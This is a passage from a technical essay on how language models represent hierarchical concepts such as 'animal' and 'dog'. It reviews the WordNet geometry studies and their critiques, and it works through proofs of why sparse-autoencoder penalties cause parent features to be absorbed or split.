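The specific part, $r=u-v$, is therefore at right angles to the shared part. If some dog words were not animals, as with hot dogs, $u-v$ would also favour those words over other non-animals, so it would no longer be a contrast only among animals and the argument would fail.

By the same reasoning, $v$ is at right angles to the difference between "dog" and "cat", and in a chain such as animal, mammal and dog, the step from animal to mammal is at right angles to the step from mammal to dog.

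Park and colleagues' result on siblings is weaker than the even spacing in the toy networks. They assume that every division of the probability among dog, cat, horse, bird and fish has an activation that produces it. If the vectors for dog, cat and fish lay on one line, any movement along it that made "fish" more likely would also change the odds of "dog" against "cat". Three siblings must therefore form a triangle, and five must form a simplex in four dimensions. But the sides need not be equal, so the result doesn't imply the cosine of −0.25 between specific parts.

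Park and colleagues also use "implication" in a narrower sense than in the running example, to mean that one list of words contains another. Their argument doesn't depend on how often the features are active, so the angle would still be a right angle whether "dog" made up 1% or 99% of the animals in the text.

### The WordNet test

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links them from general to specific. For each set, Park and colleagues collected all the words below it in the hierarchy. They kept the 593 noun sets and 364 verb sets for which at least 50 of the collected words were in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B and got largely similar results.

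They estimated each vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis. If $g$ is the whitened vector of a random word from the category, the estimate is

$$\hat v=\big(\tilde g^{T}\,\mathrm{E}[g]\big)\,\tilde g,\qquad \tilde g\;\propto\;\mathrm{Cov}(g)^{\dagger}\,\mathrm{E}[g],$$

where $\tilde g$ has unit length and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. This favours directions along which the words of the category have a high average and vary little.

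In one test, Park and colleagues fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The theory predicts that a word's projection, divided by $\lVert \hat v\rVert^2$, is 1 if the word is in the category and 0 otherwise. The averages came close to both values for most categories. When they shuffled the word vectors among the words, the held-out words averaged about 0, so the fit depends on meaning.

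They then measured the cosine between $u-v$ and $v$ for each child and its parent. It was close to 0, as predicted, but not when they centred the vectors without whitening them.

### Made-up categories have the same geometry

In high dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly at right angles. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this property and the whitening explain the main results, which would then not be evidence about hierarchy.

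Golechha and colleagues reran the original code on two sets of categories that should not have this structure. One set consisted of nonsense groups of about a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The other grouped emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness. Both sets showed the same right angles as the animal categories, and the nonsense groups also formed simplices. The animal categories still formed simplices when the researchers replaced Gemma's trained token vectors with random ones.

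The reason is easiest to see in a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all token vectors exactly orthogonal. Take any five tokens with orthogonal unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_5$, call the group a parent and call the first token its child. With $v=(e_1+\dots+e_5)/5$ and $u=e_1$,

$$u\cdot v=\tfrac15=\lVert v\rVert^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\cdot(u-v)=0 .$$

The right angle is exact for any group of words. Whitening can't make all of Gemma's token vectors orthogonal, because there are far more tokens than dimensions, but two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Simplices are just as easy to get, because a few random points in so many dimensions almost never lie on a common line or plane.

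The emotion words are weaker evidence than the nonsense groups. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, so they regard a right angle between them as a defect of the method. But a text about a wedding after a bereavement can make both kinds of word likely. Joy and sadness also share a part, as "dog" and "cat" do, and this shared part can offset their opposition.

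The 2025 conference version of Park and colleagues' paper includes controls for these problems. They recalculated the cosine between $u-v$ and $v$ with shuffled token vectors, and with a random category in place of the parent. They also repeated the tests using 70% of the words, drawn separately for each category, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's.

| | All words | 70% of words, drawn separately |
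|---|---|---|
| Real parent and child | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Shuffled token vectors | Near 0 | About −0.2 |
| Random category as parent | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |

The random parent is a poor control because subtracting an unrelated vector $p$ from $u$ leaves a component of $-p$. If $p$ is at right angles to $u$ and the same length, the cosine between $u-p$ and $p$ is about −0.71. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same criticism and calls the contrast largely trivial.

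Shuffling is more useful. When all words are included, it confirms that containment alone produces the right angle, which Park and colleagues acknowledge and derive in an appendix. The −0.2 in the other column doesn't need a semantic explanation either. For simple averages of unrelated word vectors, drawing 70% of the parent's words and 70% of the child's separately gives a cosine of about −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.14 when it has five times as many. The interesting result is that real categories stay near 0 under the same sampling, so their words must have enough in common that different samples yield nearly the same vector.

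Sibling categories provide better evidence than parents and children, because siblings' word lists need not overlap. In the real model, categories that are close in WordNet had similar vectors, as expected if "mammal" and "bird" both contain the vector for "animal". In the shuffled data, parents and children remained similar, but siblings were nearly orthogonal. Neither the containment of one word list in another nor the high number of dimensions can explain this difference. The vectors for mammals and birds share a component that random vectors lack, and this shared component matters more for the study of hierarchies than the right angle does.

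### Hierarchy in word statistics and in distances

This shared component need not come from a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart, whose theory derives broad-to-fine components from word co-occurrence, also applied Park and colleagues' test to artificial vectors. They assumed only that the association between two words decays exponentially with their distance in WordNet. For a small tree of organisms, the association falls by about 71% with each step at the fitted rate. They report that parent vectors calculated from such data are also nearly orthogonal to the child-minus-parent differences, but not exactly so, even without noise.

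Nava and Wyart tested word vectors from word2vec and Gemma-2B against a stricter baseline than a random parent. Across binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each root word, both sets of vectors matched the theory much better than versions with the words shuffled. The result for Gemma held with and without whitening. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful to the model but did not arise because it is useful. Their evidence fits the first claim but doesn't establish the second, because showing that word statistics are enough to produce the organisation doesn't rule out a contribution from the model's task.

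Other researchers look for hierarchy in distances instead of angles. Hyperbolic space expands exponentially with distance from a point, so it has room for the growing number of branches in a tree. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), a review, cites an early method that represented WordNet's nouns better in two hyperbolic dimensions than in 200 ordinary ones. Ordinary language models aren't built to use hyperbolic space, but the distances between their activations could still be tree-like.

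The usual measure of how tree-like a set of distances is takes four points, splits them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, and adds up the distances within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest of the three sums are always equal, so half the difference between them, $\delta$, measures the departure from a tree. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) applies this measure to ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using prompts on mathematics, code, common sense and truthfulness. The activations were least tree-like in the middle layers and usually became more tree-like in the final layers.

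This is weak evidence about concepts because the points are the tokens of a prompt, not categories and their members. A low $\delta$ also doesn't require a hierarchy with several levels. If all the points are equally far apart, as orthogonal vectors of equal length are, the three sums are equal and $\delta$ is 0. Such points fit a tree with a single branching point, so high dimensions can again produce a low $\delta$ without nested categories.

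### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and measure the effect on the output. Park and colleagues added the vector for the change from "plant" to "animal" to the final activation. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while those of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. Under the theory, the log-odds should not change for any reptile-mammal pair, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.22, or a factor of about 3.4 in the odds for an individual pair. Because the vector was added at the last layer, its effect on each token's logit is its dot product with that token's vector, whatever the text. The intervention therefore expresses the geometry as probabilities and cannot test earlier computation.

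In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) intervened in the intermediate layers of two Llama and two Qwen3 models. They studied places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. The names of these entities could be several tokens long, which Park and colleagues' method does not allow. They kept only facts that the model already got right.

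For each level of the hierarchy, they approximated the model's computation from child to parent with a linear map, and used its inverse to obtain a vector for each parent. They tested these vectors on branches that were not used to train the map. For places, they trained it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa. Accuracy is the share of children whose activation has its largest dot product with the correct parent's vector. For the causal test, they subtracted the correct parent's vector, such as France's for "Paris", and added another parent's, such as Germany's. A swap succeeded if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table compares the maps with a simpler method that averages the activations of each parent's children.

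| | Accuracy, averaging | Accuracy, linear map | Swaps, averaging | Swaps, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

A category's average activation identified the parent in 44% of the organism cases but changed the answer in only 18%. A parent can be easy to read from an activation even when changing its direction has little effect on the output. On organism examples that all four models knew, Qwen3 14B reached an accuracy of 0.80, but only 12% of the swaps worked. Llama 3.2 3B reached 0.90, and 65% of the swaps worked. Sakata and colleagues acknowledge that the extent to which the models encode the hierarchy varies.

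The arrangement may also depend on the prompt. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that a rule stated in the prompt can determine whether a model arranges a set of concepts as a cycle or as a branching tree, and that editing the activations directly can switch one arrangement to the other. The effect appeared cleanly only in larger models. A tree found with one set of prompts may therefore not be the structure the model uses with another. Park and colleagues' token vectors can't show this dependence because they are the same in every context.

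The overlap between related concepts is the important result for a dictionary. If $v$ and $r$ are orthogonal and equally long, the directions for "animal" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.71 before anyone trains an autoencoder. Park and colleagues warned that an autoencoder might find such directions hard to separate, and suggested looking for $v$ and the differences $u_i-v$ instead. But this overlap does not measure how often two features are active together. The 25% and 5% in the running example are rates of activity on text, which word lists do not contain.

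These experiments also haven't tested the implication itself. Swapping France for Germany replaces one parent with a mutually exclusive one. A test of "dog implies animal" would remove $v$ from the activation on "dog" and check whether the model stops making the predictions that apply to animals in general but still distinguishes dogs from cats. Removing $r$ should have the opposite effect. If removing $v$ changed nothing, the model might be getting the general facts about animals directly from its representation of "dog", even though the geometry contains a shared part.

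## Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorbing the parent

Suppose a language model stores "animal" and "dog" as a shared direction $v$ and a dog-specific direction $r$ at right angles to it. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction could reconstruct every activation exactly. But Chanin and colleagues prove that a different pair of latents, in which the "animal" latent does not fire on dogs, has a lower sparsity penalty.

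### The proof

Let $v$ and $r$ have length 1, and let each feature be either fully on or fully off. The activation is 0 when there is no animal, $v$ for an animal that is not a dog, and $v+r$ for a dog. (Cats and horses have specific parts too. Assume that these are orthogonal to $v$ and $r$ and have latents of their own. Their cost is then the same in every case below, so the calculation ignores it.)

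Chanin and colleagues consider an autoencoder without biases, whose weights depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | $v-\delta r$ | $v$ |
| "Dog" | $r$ | $r+\delta v$ |

At $\delta=0$ each latent reads and writes its own feature. At $\delta=1$ absorption is complete. On an animal that is not a dog, the latents are

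$$f_{animal}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((v-\delta r)\cdot v\big)=1,\qquad f_{dog}=\mathrm{ReLU}(r\cdot v)=0,$$

and the reconstruction is $v$, as it should be. On a dog they are

$$f_{animal}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((v-\delta r)\cdot(v+r)\big)=1-\delta,\qquad f_{dog}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(r\cdot(v+r)\big)=1,$$

and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,v+(r+\delta v)=v+r .$$

Whatever the "animal" latent no longer contributes, the "dog" latent adds. The reconstruction is therefore exact for every $\delta$, and only the sparsity term distinguishes one value from another. Let $p_{11}$ be the rate of inputs with both parent and child, and $p_{10}$ the rate of inputs with the parent alone. The expected L1 cost is

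$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}.$$

In the running example, $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20, so the sparsity penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. It falls at a constant rate as absorption increases, and the reconstruction loss does not rise to offset it. Within this family of weights, any positive $\lambda$, however small, therefore favours full absorption.

By the end, only the encoder of the "animal" latent has changed. Its decoder direction is still $v$, so the latent still looks like a complete detector for animals.

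### Unit-length decoders

Part of this saving comes only from a longer decoder direction, since that of the "dog" latent grows from length 1 to $\sqrt2$ as $\delta$ rises to 1. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the "dog" latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1 to produce the same reconstruction. The cost becomes

$$p_{11}\big(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\big)+p_{10},$$

which is still 0.30 without absorption but about 0.27 with full absorption. The saving shrinks from 0.05 to 0.029. It doesn't vanish, and the cost still falls at every step from $\delta=0$ to $\delta=1$. Some implementers leave the lengths free and multiply each activation by its decoder's length in the penalty. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that this version has the same optima up to scaling, so the figure of 0.27 applies to it as well.

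The rest of the reduction in the L1 penalty is geometric. The path from 0 to $v+r$ along $v$ and then along $r$ has length 2, while the straight line has length $\sqrt2$. With unit-length decoders and no bias, the L1 penalty of an exact reconstruction is at least the length of the activation. Full absorption reaches this minimum on every input, with a penalty of 1 for other animals and $\sqrt2$ for dogs. It therefore has the lowest L1 penalty of any exact reconstruction under these conditions on this small data set, which is a stronger result than Chanin and colleagues prove.

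### Counting latents instead of adding them up

Decoder length does not affect an L0 penalty. When the input is a dog, two latents are active for any $\delta$ below 1, and one is active at $\delta=1$.

| Expected cost | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, decoder lengths as in the proof | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| L1, unit-length decoders | 0.30 | 0.281 | 0.271 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

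The L0 saving is as large as in the original proof, but it arrives all at once. Halfway to absorption there is nothing to gain, so a method that follows the slope of the loss gets no guidance from a pure count. In practice, autoencoders trained with an L0 penalty use a smoothed version of the count, which does have a slope. (The family in the proof is not the only candidate when several children can be active together, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive the L0 penalty above which one shared latent costs less than separate latents for the children.)

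A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but absorption can still lower its reconstruction error because only $K$ latents can be active on each input. If $K=1$, a dog needs two latents without absorption, so the reconstruction must leave out either $v$ or $r$, which gives a squared error of 1 on 5% of inputs. Full absorption reduces this error to 0. When $K$ is larger, absorption frees one of the $K$ active latents for another feature.

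Chanin and colleagues' example used BatchTopK, which pools the budget over a batch so that some inputs can use more latents than others. The budget averaged two latents per input. The data had twelve orthogonal features: a parent active on 40% of inputs, a child active on 60% of those, and ten independent features each active on 15% of inputs. On average, 2.14 features were active per input, which exceeded the budget. Absorbing the parent uses 0.24 fewer latents per input, which reduces the total to 1.90, and the trained autoencoder did absorb it. With a budget large enough for all twelve features, the autoencoder could have reconstructed the data perfectly with or without absorption, and this pressure to absorb would have disappeared.

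*sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, a post from the winter 2024–25 round of a research training programme, contains a similar proof sketch with elephants as the child. It uses the same family of weights and even the same symbols, so it provides little independent support. It does try to cover a general $L_p$ norm, for which it gives a cost of $p_{11}(2-\delta)^{1/p}+p_{10}$. This is correct at both ends and for $p=1$. In between, the norm of the two activations $(1-\delta,\,1)$ is actually

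$$\big((1-\delta)^p+1\big)^{1/p},$$

which also falls as $\delta$ rises, so the conclusion survives the slip. It does not survive unit-length decoders for every $p$. With $p=2$, a dog costs $\sqrt2$ both without absorption and with full absorption. The reward for full absorption depends on a penalty that favours few active latents, as L1 and L0 do.

### When the child sometimes appears alone

The proof assumes that "dog" never occurs without "animal". Exceptions such as hot dogs add a third kind of input, with activation $r$. The calculation below extends Chanin and colleagues' proof and is not part of it.

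On the input $r$, the "animal" latent is silent and the "dog" latent fires at 1. The reconstruction is $r+\delta v$, which contains a share of "animal" that does not belong there, and the squared error is $\delta^2$. If such inputs occur at rate $p_{01}$, the total loss is

$$p_{01}\,\delta^2+\lambda\big[p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}+p_{01}\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives

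$$\delta^*=\frac{\lambda\,p_{11}}{2\,p_{01}},$$

with a maximum of 1. The "animal" latent then fires on dogs at $1-\delta^*$, so any value between 0 and 1 is partial absorption, and its extent grows with the penalty. The table keeps "dog" at 5% and "animal" at 25% of inputs and changes only how often they coincide.

| Share of "dog" activations without "animal" | $\delta^*$ at $\lambda=0.02$ | $\delta^*$ at $\lambda=0.1$ |
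|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 75% (independent) | 0.003 | 0.02 |

A few exceptions therefore matter a lot when the penalty is weak, but a strong penalty can outweigh them. With unit-length decoders, the value of 0.45 drops to about 0.30 because the longer diagonal makes absorption less beneficial.

### Why independent features are different

If "animal" and "dog" were independent, inputs with "dog" but not "animal" would be three times as common as inputs with both. Any $\delta$ above 0 would wrongly add some of the animal direction to the reconstruction of every input with "dog" alone. Exact reconstruction would therefore require $\delta=0$, which rules out the proof's way of lowering the sparsity penalty without adding reconstruction error.

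The last row of the table is not quite zero, but only because the calculation leaves out biases. A decoder bias can add a little of $v$ to every reconstruction, which allows the "animal" latent to fire slightly less on all animals. The "dog" latent is useful for the same purpose only to the extent that it predicts an animal better than the bias does. Including the bias gives, for a small $\lambda$,

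$$\delta^*\approx\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{p_{11}}{p_{01}}-\frac{p_{10}}{p_{00}}\right),$$

where $p_{00}$ is the rate of inputs with neither feature. The first fraction is the odds of an animal given a dog, and the second is the odds of an animal when there is no dog. Independence makes the two equal, and the incentive disappears. As $p_{01}$ approaches zero, the first fraction grows without limit. Ordinary correlation produces a small distortion that shrinks with the penalty, whereas strict implication leads to full absorption at any penalty.

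This comparison assumes two latents for two features. With a spare latent, an L1 penalty rewards merging even for independent features. A third latent in the direction $v+r$ would reduce the penalty by about 0.59 on every input with both features. This is the feature composition seen in "red triangle". At these rates, though, it would lower the expected penalty by only 0.007, and it would use up a latent. Under implication, the expected reduction is four times as large and needs no extra latent. The autoencoder never has to represent a dog without an animal, so the latent that would have done so can represent the combination.

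### Overlapping directions and varying strengths

Features in superposition are not exactly orthogonal, and they are seldom simply on or off. If $v$ and $r$ overlap, the encoders in the proof no longer give exact reconstructions, because an animal that is not a dog also slightly activates the "dog" latent. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty if an encoder can produce the right activations. With unit-length decoders, it saves 0.59 per dog when $v$ and $r$ are orthogonal and 0.52 when their cosine is 0.1.

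Dorrell proves a much more general result for dictionary learning with an L1 penalty and unit-length decoders, but without a specific encoder, so each latent's activation on each input can be chosen freely. In this setting, a dictionary is never at a local optimum if one latent fires only when another does and their decoder directions differ by any angle.

A small change to the dictionary shows why. Suppose that the "dog" latent fires only alongside the "animal" latent and that $c$ is the cosine between their decoder directions. Add a small amount $\epsilon$ of the animal direction to the "dog" decoder, and lower $f_{animal}$ by $\epsilon f_{dog}$ to compensate. The reconstruction stays the same. The penalty for "animal" falls by $\epsilon f_{dog}$, while the penalty for "dog" rises by about $\epsilon c f_{dog}$, because its decoder direction is now longer and its activation has to grow when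 the length returns to 1. In units of the L1 cost, the net change is

$$-\epsilon\,(1-c)\,f_{dog},$$

which is a saving unless $c=1$. If the dog feature also occurred alone, there would be inputs where $f_{animal}$ is already zero and cannot go any lower, so the argument would fail. Full absorption also removes the problem. The "animal" latent now fires only on animals that are not dogs, the two latents exclude each other, and Dorrell finds that exclusive latents are stable for any arrangement of their directions if each is silent at least half the time.

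His result shows that some absorption lowers the loss, but not how much absorption is best. If the strength of "animal" varies from dog to dog, the "dog" latent can add only the smallest of these strengths without overshooting on some inputs, and the "animal" latent must supply the rest. Absorption can therefore also be partial for this reason, as Chanin and colleagues observed in a simulation with slightly varying strengths. If the strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1 while $r$ stays fixed, every $\delta$ overshoots on some dogs. With the original proof's decoder lengths, the best compromise satisfies $\delta^2=\lambda(1-\delta)$, or $\delta\approx0.27$ at $\lambda=0.1$. The proof's prediction of full absorption at any penalty therefore depends heavily on fixed strengths.

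### Why tied weights block this solution

In a tied autoencoder, each latent uses the same direction for its encoder and decoder. In the proof, these two directions are equal only at $\delta=0$, so tying them rules out every absorbing member of the family.

The obstacle extends beyond that family. A dog's activation differs from another animal's only by $r$, so the "animal" latent can fire less on dogs only if its encoder has a negative component along $r$. A bias can't do this, because it lowers the input to the ReLU equally for dogs and other animals. But in a tied autoencoder the decoder has the same negative component, so the latent also subtracts some of $r$ whenever it fires on a cat or a horse. With the direction $v-\delta r$, the squared error is $\delta^2$ on 20% of inputs. The "dog" latent could correct this error only by firing on animals that aren't dogs, which would increase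 the sparsity penalty.

Tying doesn't prevent every kind of mixing, however. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, analyse a tied autoencoder that has only one latent for a parent and its child. The reconstruction error is lowest when the latent's direction lies between $v$ and $v+r$, and adding an L1 penalty does not bring it back to $v$. If the direction makes an angle $\varphi$ with $v$, the reconstruction error without biases is

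$$p_{10}\sin^2\varphi+p_{11}(1-\sin2\varphi),$$

which is smallest when $\tan2\varphi=2p_{11}/p_{10}$. For "animal" and "dog" this gives an angle of about 13°, so the latent contains roughly a quarter as much of $r$ as of $v$. This is hedging, which changes the encoder and the decoder in the same way, so tying them does nothing to stop it.

### From the cheapest solution to a trained dictionary

A proof that one solution has a lower loss than another does not show that training will find the lower-loss solution. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge this by assuming that the autoencoder learns weights of the form they define.

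Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study how training can get stuck. Their loss contains only the reconstruction error, and sparsity comes from the activation function. Training can get stuck at a partial minimum, where changing neither the encoder alone nor the decoder alone can reduce the loss, as long as each latent continues to respond to the same features. One of their examples has two orthogonal features and two latents. One latent responds to both features and reconstructs either of them as half of their sum, while the other latent never fires. A perfect solution exists, but neither layer can move towards it by itself. Tang and colleagues argue that hierarchies produce absorption patterns that are partial minima, so a dictionary might remain in such a pattern even without a sparsity penalty to reward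 it.

But their theory is hard to apply to a strict parent and child. Like the analysis by Elhage and colleagues, it approximates the loss by counting only inputs with a single active feature, so it would exclude every input with a dog, because the parent feature is active too.

The extended formula for imperfect implication also fails to predict the size of the effect in at least one trained autoencoder, though it gets the direction right. Chanin and colleagues ran a simulation in which 95% of the child's activations came with the parent. At the L1 coefficient they list for this set-up, 0.00003, the formula gives a $\delta^*$ below 0.001, but the parent's latent fired about a third more weakly beside the child's latent than alone. Their software may scale the penalty differently, or training may have stopped before it reached the minimum.

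Dorrell checked his condition on a real dictionary, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with web pages. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million pairs, he found no violations on the kind of text used in training. When he ran the same dictionary on French and German Wikipedia or on code, he found violations that tended to be hierarchical. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a latent for words such as "as" and "like" did. The condition is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, so passing it doesn't prove that training found the best dictionary. But the result suggests that training removes strictly nested latents, as the theory predicts. A researcher who finds no such latents in a dictionary therefore can't conclude that the language model has no nested features, because the L1 objective would have removed the latents either way.

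## When the parent latent disappears, and what activations cannot decide

After the "dog" latent absorbs the parent direction, the "animal" latent still fires on cats, horses, birds and fish. But absorbing the parent direction improves sparsity just as much for each of those four kinds as it did for dogs. Every animal in the running example is one of these five kinds, so once all five latents have absorbed the parent direction, the "animal" latent never fires.

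### Five latents instead of six

Suppose $v$ and the specific parts $r_i$ are unit vectors, $v$ is orthogonal to every $r_i$, and every feature is either fully on or fully off. Then every animal input is $v+r_i$ for exactly one $i$. One dictionary has a latent for $v$ and one for each $r_i$. Another has only five latents, one for each whole-child direction $u_i=v+r_i$.

| | Parent plus specific parts | Whole children |
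|---|---|---|
| Latents needed | 6 | 5 |
| Active latents on an animal | 2 | 1 |
| Expected L0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Expected L1, unit-length decoders | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The whole-child dictionary is at least as good in every row, so a standard training objective favours splitting the parent completely. This depends on the siblings being exclusive and exhaustive. If a dog and a cat could be active together and the model added the "animal" direction $v$ only once, the activation would be $v+r_{dog}+r_{cat}$, but two whole-child latents would add $v$ twice. If some animals had no latent of their own, the dictionary would still need a latent for $v$ to represent them.

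Complete splitting is less misleading than absorption by a single child, because it leaves no latent that looks like an animal detector but misses dogs. At least one of the five latents still fires on every animal, so anyone who knows which five they are can rebuild the detector by checking whether any of them is active.

### Two exact descriptions of the same activations

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so reconstruction error can't show which one matches the model's features. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because both would reconstruct the new inputs exactly too.

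Even the direction of the parent is partly a matter of convention. For any vector $w$,

$$u_i = w+(u_i-w),$$

so any $w$ could serve as the parent. With $w=u_{dog}$, a dog would be the default animal, and a cat would be a dog plus a correction. Requiring the specific parts to sum to zero rules this out, and so does the right angle that Park and colleagues derived. But their argument for the right angle comes from how the model's last layer turns activations into words, which is information from outside the activations.

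*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves that a dictionary is unique, up to the order and scale of its directions, if the data meet certain conditions. One condition is that, for each feature, the sets of simultaneously active features that contain it have no other feature in common. "Animal" meets this condition, since {animal, dog} and {animal, cat} share only "animal", but "dog" does not, because it occurs only in {animal, dog}. The theorem also requires many inputs with the same active features in different proportions, whereas in the running example every dog has the same activation.

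Other guarantees exclude hierarchies in a similar way. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes that features seldom occur together, but a child always occurs with its parent. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) links the problem to overlap between feature directions, which allows several sparse combinations to produce the same activation. Here, however, $v$ and $r_{dog}$ are at right angles, so overlap isn't the cause.

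### Strengths that vary separately

The ambiguity shrinks if "animal" and "dog" vary independently in strength. The dog inputs then have the form $x_0v+x_1r_{dog}$ and lie across a plane instead of at one point. A single latent can only reconstruct inputs along one line in that plane.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, analyse this case for families with one parent and two exclusive children, one of which is active whenever the parent is. They prove that a large enough dictionary with low enough error, and with the right number of active latents, recovers when the parent and each child are active, at least for the more common families. It need not recover their directions, because for any $\lambda\ge 0$ (here just a number, not the sparsity penalty)

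$$x_0v+x_1r=(x_0+\lambda x_1)\,v+x_1\,(r-\lambda v).$$

The right-hand side uses a different child direction, but both latents still fire on the same inputs. A negative $\lambda$ would give the absorbing weights from the proof by Chanin and colleagues. With fixed strengths, those weights can keep the parent's latent at zero on dogs. If a child can be stronger than its parent, however, the parent's latent would have to be negative on some inputs, which a ReLU does not allow.

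A sparse dictionary may omit the parent even when the parent is identifiable. Suppose the strengths of the parent and dog features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best single latent for dogs leaves an average squared error of $1/12\approx0.083$ per dog, out of an average squared length of $2/3$. Using two latents on every dog removes this error, but it lowers the total loss only if the L0 penalty per active latent is below 0.083.

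Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a parent latent lost in a medium-sized dictionary will return in a larger one. They found examples in two models that turn whole texts into vectors. In one, a latent for words beginning with "a" covered 96% of the "ab" cases in a dictionary of 512 latents, 24% at 2,048 and 95% at 131,072. But the larger dictionaries also had more active latents per input, and the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had just as many. The number of active latents may therefore matter more than the size of the dictionary.

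### What could decide between the descriptions

Researchers disagree about what a missing parent latent means. On one view, it is a failure, because the model represents "animal" and the dictionary has no latent for it. Chanin and colleagues count missed firings of a parent's latent as errors, and Peng and colleagues expect a dictionary with an adequate budget to recover the parent. On the other view, whole-child latents are an equally valid description. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes close to this view by describing the general feature "blue" as a positive combination of "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". It suggests that the dictionary learns the specific features instead because they do not overlap and are sparser, which makes them easier to recover.

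A sentence can mention an animal without saying what kind it is. If the activation is then the parent vector $v$ alone, a dictionary of five whole children can reconstruct it with one latent at half strength, which leaves a squared error of 0.5, or with all five at a fifth of full strength, which is exact but not sparse. If such inputs are common, a separate latent for $v$ is worthwhile.

This partly supports the failure view, because it shows that the model can represent an animal without a kind. But a dictionary with $v$ and the five $u_i$ needs only one active latent per input, so its "animal" latent would fire only on unspecified animals. A defender of whole-child latents can call "unspecified animal" a sixth sibling, although all five $u_i$ contain the same amount of $v$, which would be an odd coincidence if $v$ were just another kind of animal. Still, finding a direction with parent-only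 inputs doesn't show that the model uses it when it processes text about dogs.

**Too few latents for all the children.** If the whole family shares one latent, the best direction for that latent is $v$. The calculation below assumes that the five specific parts are evenly spaced, as in the simplex, and ignores biases.

| Latents for the family | Lowest expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
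| 2 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0 |

In every row, a dictionary can reach the lowest possible error with only one latent active for each animal, by dividing the animals into groups. With two latents, it could use one for dogs and another for the other animals, or one for dogs and cats and another for the other three. So once the family has two latents, the dictionary does not need one that fires on all animals.

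A general latent in a small dictionary therefore shows little more than that the five activations overlap. Any five vectors with this much overlap have a useful average, and a dictionary with one latent for them would learn that average whether or not the model uses it. So if the general latent disappears in a larger dictionary, that dictionary hasn't necessarily lost one of the model's features.

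Later computation that reads the parent is the most relevant evidence. The Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe their statistics, from features of the model, which its later layers use. Its example has four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. A sparse dictionary would learn one latent for each object. But later layers could read colour and shape separately from the same activations, and the model's features would then be the two colours and the two shapes.

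Suppose that 20 units in a later layer respond equally to every animal, and that each of the five kinds of animal has four more units that respond only to it. With a parent latent, a diagram of these connections needs 40 links, 20 from "animal" to the general units and 20 from the specific parts to the other units. Without the parent latent, each general unit needs a link from all five whole-child latents. That makes 100 links, and the 20 links to the specific units bring the total to 120. If there were no general units, the parent latent would have no links, and both diagrams would need only the 20 links to the specific units.

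The failure view is right if later layers read $v$ by itself, because a whole-child dictionary then spreads a single variable across five latents. If they only read each kind separately, "animal" is a category that researchers brought to the data. Later layers could also do some of both, since some units in a layer might respond to any animal and others to the complete pattern for a dog. Neither dictionary alone would then match everything the model does.

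A unit that adds up five separate responses and a unit that reads $v$ once give the same output on all natural inputs if every animal is one of the five, so observing the later layers can't distinguish them in that case. A researcher has to change $v$ and $r_i$ independently and measure the effect.

### Counting bits instead of latents

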